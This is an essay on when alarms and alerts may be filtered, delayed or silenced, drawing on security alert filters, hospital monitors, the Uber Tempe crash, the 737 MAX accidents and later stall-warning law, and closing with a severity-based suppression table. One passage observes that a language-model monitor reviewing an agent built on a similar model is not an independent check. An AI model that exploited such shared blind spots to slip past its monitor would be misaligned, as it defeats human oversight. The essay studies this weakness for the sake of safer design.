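Some filters can recognise unfamiliar alerts. DeepCASE, for example, groups similar alerts and gives no score to a new one that doesn't fit. When Turcotte and colleagues compared it with their own system, it left an average of 8,558 of 127,152 simulated alerts unscored, and about three quarters of those were malicious. DeepCASE caught 93% of malicious alerts if the researchers ignored the unscored ones, but only 67% if they counted them as missed. A team that uses such a filter should show people the alerts it can't score, as COMPOSER does by labelling some sepsis predictions "indeterminate".

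An AI filter can become less accurate when conditions in a hospital change. A ward may buy new monitors, admit sicker patients or start using a different kind of electrode, and any of these can alter what a false alarm looks like. Staff may not notice the loss of accuracy because the filter's scores can still look plausible.

Experience with handwritten rules suggests that people seldom recheck what they have hidden. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alerts, its maintainers often add an exclusion, for example for a backup program that looks suspicious but is harmless. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years.

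Many of these exclusions may still be right. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found no sign that maintainers withdrew an exclusion sooner when the affected rule was the collection's only protection against a type of attack. Maintainers would probably withdraw those exclusions sooner if they were reviewing exclusions by their possible consequences.

### Filters that fail with the system they watch

A filter is most useful when it checks an alarm against a different signal from the one that triggered it. If an electrode comes loose, the heart monitor may report that the heart has stopped. A filter that reads only that electrode cannot reliably distinguish this false alarm from a real one, but a filter that also reads blood pressure can detect that the pulse continues. The recordings in the 2015 competition included at least one pulse signal for this reason, and Aboukhalil and colleagues' algorithm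 also used one.

A fault in the extra sensor could also cause the filter to suppress a true alarm, for example if a blood-pressure line keeps transmitting old data. The filter should therefore show the alarm when the extra sensor's signal is missing or frozen.

Software can share weaknesses in the same way. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, all five designs missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed fewer than ten of the same alerts. Some of the overlap must come from alerts that are hard for any system, and AIDA later caught 23 of the 26 with the same model, so the model doesn't explain all the misses. Still, five filters built on one model are not five independent checks. The same concern applies when a language model reviews the actions of an agent that runs on a similar model.

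On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows what can happen when software holds back a response while it checks its own assessment. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

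The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the driver could take over, but it did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The delay was fixed, not learned, but it had the same purpose as a learned filter and the same weakness, because the check relied on sensors and software that had already been wrong about the situation for more than four seconds. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash.

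An alert at the start of the delay might not have saved Herzberg. The driver had been looking at her phone, and 1.2 seconds is very little time for a distracted person to understand a warning and brake. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. Immediate hard braking would probably have helped more than an alert, since one second of it could have cut the car's speed by about a third. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

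### Vanishing medical disclaimers

Warnings can also disappear without a separate filter. A language model's training influences whether it adds a warning to an answer, and developers may change this without meaning to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from different years on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers that acknowledged in some way that the model was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

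There is a good case that this removed a nuisance. A sentence such as "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether the answer is correct or dangerous, so it doesn't help the reader tell which it is. Most chatbot users also know that they aren't talking to a doctor. If the sentence appears under every answer, they will probably stop reading it, and may then overlook a more useful warning in the same place.

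The argument against removing disclaimers is that models now sound more authoritative, and some users may not realise how often they are wrong. The remaining disclaimers were less common in answers about emergencies and drug interactions, where a mistake would do most harm, than in answers about mental health.

The study counted disclaimers, so it can't show whether their loss hurt anyone. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer, so a model could drop the standard sentence and still tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Losing that advice would be much more serious than losing the disclaimer. Researchers could test the effect of warnings by randomly giving people answers with no warning, a standard disclaimer or a warning specific to their symptoms, and comparing how many seek care when they need it. The specific warning seems the most likely to help, because readers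 would learn what to watch for and what to do.

### Trials, demotion and audits

The safest way to start is a silent trial, in which the filter records which alerts it would hide but people still see them all. Its mistakes harm nobody, and the team can compare its decisions with what happened. The Saudi sepsis trial and the Kenyan clinics used silent alerts in a similar way.

A silent trial has to last long enough to include real events, which may take years for the rarest ones, by the rule of three. Teams can partly make up for missing events with recordings from elsewhere or simulated attacks, though these may be easier to recognise than the events they stand in for. A silent trial also can't show how people will behave once they see fewer alerts. They may respond better to the remaining alerts, or stop checking for problems that the filter hides.

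The next step could be to demote alerts instead of deleting them. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked security alerts by features such as how rare they were and how many different alerts the same computer had raised. Their ranking had an average AUC of 0.92 across eight sets of alerts, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Every alert stays on such a list, and analysts can work down it for as long as they have time.

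Ranking an alert low on a long list can have the same effect as deleting it. An AUC of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of the false alerts rank above a real one, or 800 out of 10,000. Many real alerts will be much nearer the top, but an analyst who reads 200 alerts a day may never reach the others. A team should measure how far down the list people actually read and count any real alert below that point as a miss.

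Someone has to keep checking the alerts that a filter removes. A random sample is easy to draw but gives weak protection. Suppose a filter removes 10,000 alerts a month, and reviewers find no real ones in a random sample of 300. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the removed alerts could still be real, or 100 a month. In a hospital with only 200 real events a month, the audit can't rule out that the filter hides half of them.

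Reviewers can learn more from the same effort if they concentrate on the most dangerous types of alert and on scores just below the threshold. Sophos samples each category of alert equally so that rare types don't disappear among the common ones. A team can also insert known real alerts and count how many the filter removes. This is especially useful for severe events, since collecting 300 inserted cases takes far less time than waiting for 300 natural ones. Some alerts may be too dangerous for any filter to remove, even one that does well in these tests.

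## How severity should limit suppression

A rule that a system should never suppress alerts about the worst outcomes, such as a stopped heart or a stalling aircraft, fails in ways that help to show what a better rule needs. Many people will find the rule obvious because these alerts seem too dangerous for a filter to remove, but it goes further and forbids every form of suppression.

### The argument from severity

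The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have limited attention, so a system that can raise many alerts must suppress some of them.
2. The loss from wrongly suppressing an alert grows with the severity of the condition it reports.
3. Therefore, a system must never suppress the most severe alerts.

The first premise is nearly right. The operators at Milford Haven could not have dealt with 275 alarms in 11 minutes. A plant can also redesign its alarms or hire more operators, but neither helps once an alarm flood has started.

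The second premise holds only if other things are equal, because the loss from suppressing an alert also depends on how much a response would help and how likely the alert is to be right. Suppose one alert could avert a loss of 1,000,000 but is right one time in a million, and another could avert a loss of 100 and is right half the time. Suppressing the first loses 1 on average, and suppressing the second loses 50.

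Even if both premises were true, they would show at most that a system should suppress less severe alerts first. The conclusion that it should never suppress a severe alert follows only if people always have enough attention for every severe alert, and presenting one never does more harm than holding it back.

An absolute rule against suppressing severe warnings still has advantages. Anyone can check whether a designer has followed it, whereas estimates of rare harms are unreliable, and people tired of false alarms have a motive to make those estimates too low. At Guam, a restriction on a warning about hitting the ground was meant to be temporary but lasted two and a half years. An absolute rule would have prevented that, and a more flexible rule should keep some of the same protection.

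### Severe conditions that can wait

Sometimes a condition is severe but nobody can usefully respond to it yet. An engine fire just after rotation is close to this case, because the crew has to fly the aircraft first. Some Boeing aircraft silence the fire bell at that point.

Suppose a developer is restoring a company's customer database from a backup. The restore will take another 40 seconds, and stopping it early would corrupt the data. Monitoring software then finds that the company's only other backup is damaged. This is serious because one more fault could destroy the data for good, but the developer can't make a new backup until the restore finishes. An immediate alert wouldn't help, and it might lead the developer to stop the restore.

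If no one can begin to respond for 40 seconds, delaying the alert by 40 seconds does no harm, however valuable the data are. Severity matters if the 40-second estimate is wrong. If the restore hangs, for example, the alert needs to appear anyway. The example also justifies only a delay, because the developer badly needs the alert once the restore has finished.

If a delay doesn't count as suppression, the argument is only that severe alerts must arrive eventually. That claim is more plausible but much weaker, and even it is hard to defend when the alert is false.

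### The false stall warnings on the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses preliminary findings from both accidents to examine how Boeing had assessed the design.

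The aircraft has two vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. On both flights the left vane gave a false high reading, about 20° above the right vane's on the Lion Air flight and 59° above on the Ethiopian one.

The false reading set off several alerts. The captain's stick shaker came on around liftoff, although the aircraft was not stalling. The captain's instruments also showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's, which triggered alerts that the readings disagreed.

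It also activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the reading from even one vane showed too high an angle of attack. Pilots could counter the push with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again after five seconds. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling back. The flight data suggest that they restored the power about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

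MCAS pushed the nose down on both aircraft, and silencing the stick shaker, which was falsely warning of a stall, would not have stopped it. But the pilots had to work out what was wrong while the control column shook and their instruments disagreed. Some of the alerts were correct and useful, because a disagreement between the instruments on the two sides is evidence that a stall warning on one side may be false. Silencing the stick shaker and keeping the other alerts would have helped the crew most.

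The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The captain cut the power to the motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. Surviving the fault depended on the crew finding the right response among several competing alerts.

### The NTSB's recommendations

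Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail when it shouldn't. But it did not simulate a faulty vane, so the pilots did not face the stick shaker or disagreement alerts that one would set off. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. According to the NTSB, none of the crews on the two accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight responded as Boeing had assumed.

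The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that when manufacturers of the MAX and all other airliners assume pilots will respond correctly to a failure, they should account for every alert the failure could trigger. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions and to require tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out quickly that the aircraft's speed probes were blocked.

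None of the seven specifically calls for a way to silence a false stall warning. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that the Canadian regulator did require one, a switch to turn off the stick shaker, because it considered the constant noise and vibration a threat to safe flying.

### A legal right to silence a stall warning

In 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the Act, from December 27, 2022, the FAA could certify an airliner only if its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide which problem to deal with first. The 737's older system did not meet this standard, and the FAA had not yet certified two versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10.

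Congress amended the law that December. According to AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022), the amendment freed Boeing from the deadline for a new alerting system but required more specific changes to every MAX. An argument for the exemption is that pilots who switch between 737 versions might make more mistakes if the alerts worked differently. The argument against it is that it excuses the MAX, whose accidents prompted the law, from the law's main alerting standard.

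The amendment added a section called *Flight crew alerting* to the U.S. Code. It requires a better system for checking the angle of attack and a "means to shut off stall warning and overspeed alerts", or changes that the FAA considers equivalent. The law doesn't limit the shut-off to false alerts, so pilots have to judge whether an alert is false. It probably includes overspeed alerts because a faulty angle-of-attack vane can also corrupt the speed reading, so a crew could get one warning to speed up and another to slow down.

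Boeing's new system runs five checks on the vanes. For example, a working vane should briefly show a high angle as the aircraft lifts its nose at takeoff, and should read near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see "AOA FAIL" with the side that failed. The stick shaker switch is a backup for faults these checks miss. AirInsight reports that the MAX 10 also has a disconnect switch for the overspeed warning.

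Boeing says its engineers reviewed several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737s, and that the new checks would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer, and future vanes may fail in new ways. Boeing doesn't report how often the checks would reject a working vane, an error that could remove a real stall warning.

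The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, and the MAX 10 on October 20. The second approval set the deadlines for the whole fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). From October 2027, a new MAX can't receive an airworthiness certificate without the changes, and from October 2029 nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them. Older aircraft can therefore fly without the full set of changes for up to three more years, although Boeing revised MCAS itself before the MAX returned to service. Boeing has to pay for the changes. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) says the agency will monitor whether US operators meet the deadline.

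Few alerts are more severe than a stall warning, because a stall can destroy an aircraft, yet US law now requires a way to shut the warning off. Severity alone therefore doesn't rule out suppression, but this doesn't mean the warning should vanish. When the FAA wrote its current alerting rule in 2010, Airbus and Embraer asked whether pilots would suppress the alert itself or only the part that demands attention. The FAA said it meant only the part that demands attention. Boeing's automatic checks go further and can prevent a false stall warning from starting, but they replace it with an alert that identifies the actual failure.

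### Failure classes and their targets

Aviation connects severity with alerts more carefully. Manufacturers assign each possible failure to one of four severity classes, and the more severe the class, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Usual limit on average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or a significantly higher workload | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
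| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

A failure that is manageable with an alert may be catastrophic without one. The FAA therefore advises manufacturers to assess a failure together with the loss of its alert, and to make an alerting system reliable enough for the function it protects.

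Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 flight hours. With an alert, the crew can always deal with it, but without one they lose the aircraft. Suppose also that the software wrongly suppresses the alert one time in 1,000. The probability of both is

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000

per flight hour. One in 100 million sounds very safe, but it is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit, the software could wrongly suppress the alert at most one time in 10,000. Even that allows nothing for a broken sensor or a crew that doesn't notice the alert.

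The uncertain miss rates of learned filters are a serious problem at this level. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 real failures without a miss to show that a filter meets the limit. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting that many would take three billion flight hours, probably more than any type of airliner will ever fly. Simulated failures can help, but only if they resemble real ones.

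### When failures are not independent

The multiplication assumes that the failure and the suppression are independent, so the failure doesn't make suppression more likely. Suppose one in 100 of these failures comes from an electrical fault that also makes the software suppress the alert. The chance of suppression when the part fails is then about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The combined probability rises to about 1.1 in 10 million per flight hour, or 110 times the limit.

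On the 737 MAX, a single faulty vane caused both the stick shaker and the action of MCAS. If the two problems had been independent and each had occurred once in 100,000 hours, both would have started in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. With a common cause, they would occur together about once in 100,000. A designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 100,000. (The rates are invented, but the error would be large at any realistic rate.)

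AI filters can have the same weakness, for example if a security filter reads logs that an intruder has altered.

The severity class can also be wrong. Boeing classed the unwanted action of MCAS in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times stricter than the limit for a major one, so the rate of one in 100 million in the example above would be too frequent for a catastrophic failure but would easily meet the limit for a major one. A rule that ties suppression to severity can therefore fail because whoever set the class assumed too much about how people would respond.

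One safeguard is to choose an alert's class by considering what would happen if it never came, or came among several others. Manufacturers should also test how quickly people respond. Once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations, the U.S. Code will require evidence of realistic pilot response times before the agency certifies an airliner.

### A rule with five factors

The two hard cases suggest that a rule for severe alerts should consider five things:

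- **Severity:** how much harm the condition could do.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards.
- **Time left:** how long the person can wait before a response comes too late.
- **Effect of a response:** whether acting on the alert would change the outcome.
- **Other cues:** whether the person would find out in some other way.

The earlier test for delaying an alert already accounts for most of these. It compares *qH*, the expected harm from presenting the alert now, with *pL*(*d*), the expected loss from a delay of *d* seconds. *L* is greater if the harm is severe or irreversible, and zero if a response can't help. The time left determines how quickly *L* grows with *d*.

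The test needs one addition for other cues. Let *c* be the chance that the person learns about the hazard in time without the alert. The system should hold the alert back only if

*qH* > *p*(1 − *c*)*L*(*d*).

The same test works for silencing a false stall warning. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that constant shaking raises the chance of a crash by 0.5 percentage points. Let *p* be the chance that, while the warning is off, the aircraft gets into a real stall that the warning would have prevented. Both mistakes lose the aircraft, so *H* and *L* are equal. With no other warning, pilots should silence the shaker only if *p* is below 0.5%. If a second, working shaker would catch 90% of real stalls, silencing the first is much safer, and they should do it whenever *p* is below 5%.

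When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, a designer should also have strong evidence that suppression helps, and should choose a mild and brief form of it. A wrong estimate of *c* does little damage if the worst outcome is a late email, but it could kill people if the alert concerns a stall.

Two events that look the same can need different alerts if only one can be reversed. If a coding agent is about to delete a database that the company can restore in five minutes, an alert that waits for a break in the developer's work may be good enough. If no backup exists, the agent should stop and ask at once.

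### Permitted forms of suppression

The next table applies the rule to set defaults for each class of failure. Failures are classed by what would happen if nobody learned about them in time. The table is an original synthesis of evidence from aviation, medicine and security, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Class | Mute the sound | Delay | Merge | Demote | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with occasional checks |
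| Major | Yes, if a message stays visible | Until the critical phase ends, with a time limit | Yes, if the shared cause is clear | Yes, if someone will read the list in time | Only if tests show an acceptable miss rate |
| Hazardous | After the person acknowledges it, or if it is false | Briefly, if it passes the delay test | Only if the combined message is at least as urgent | Only after the person acknowledges it | Only duplicates and alerts from a failed sensor |
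| Catastrophic | Only if it is false, or during a permitted delay | For seconds, if it passes the delay test by a wide margin | Only if one response deals with every fault | No | Only alerts from a failed sensor, with a failure alert in their place |

In the last two rows, "false" means that evidence from another source contradicts the alert, not just an impatient user's opinion. The system should also display a message while an alert in these rows is muted.

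Under these defaults, a 737 crew could silence a false stick shaker but would still see that the stall warning was off. A security team could let a tested filter remove alerts about routine website scans, but not alerts that an intruder has gained administrator rights. The defaults would have ruled out the restriction at Guam, because it removed a warning about a catastrophic event for everyone without replacing it.

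A hospital or software company would need to define the classes for itself and have someone other than the alert's designer assign them. Otherwise designers could call every failure catastrophic to protect their alerts, as happened with alarm priorities at Milford Haven, or call a failure minor to get rid of a nuisance alert.

### Whether the limits on removal do more harm than good

The most serious objection to the table is that its limits on removing severe alerts could kill people. People will stop responding to a severe alert that is nearly always false, and they will keep ignoring it if filters aren't allowed to remove any of the false ones.

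Suppose a hospital's monitors raise 10,000 alarms for a deadly heart rhythm, of which 100 are real. Nurses are so used to false alarms that they respond properly to only 70 of the real ones. A filter would remove 9,000 false alarms and two real ones. If nurses then responded properly to 90% of the 98 remaining real alarms, they would help about 88 patients. A hospital that followed the table could not use the filter, so about 18 more patients would go without help.

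The hospital might not need much evidence to justify the filter, either. As long as nurses respond to 90% of the remaining real alarms, the filter could hide up to 22% of real alarms without doing worse than the present system. Testing the filter on twelve independent real events, with none hidden, would be enough to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. That is far fewer than the 30,000 events in the airliner example, because the nurses already miss many real alarms.

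The table also makes a partly artificial distinction between alert thresholds and filters. It permits a detector that raises an alert only when the risk reaches 10%, but forbids one that raises alerts from 1% and then filters out those below 10%. If both use the same scores, people see exactly the same alerts.

TCAS is another difficult case. The table would have ruled out its original height limit, but that limit may have prevented more accidents than it caused when the system could not yet recognise aircraft on the ground.

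These are good reasons to treat the table as defaults that evidence can override. The case for the filter depends on nurses responding better once it is in use, and their new response rate is the least certain number in the example. If they responded to only 71% of the remaining real alarms, the filter would help slightly fewer patients than the old system. A trial should therefore count how many real emergencies receive a proper response with and without the filter, including the ones it hides. If more patients get help with the filter, the hospital should use it despite the table.

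The objection is much weaker for alerts that people rarely receive. Most pilots rarely feel a stick shaker outside training, so stall warnings take up little of their attention, and filtering those warnings could do little to improve their response. The same is true of a coding agent that asks for permission twice a month, before it deletes something nobody can restore.
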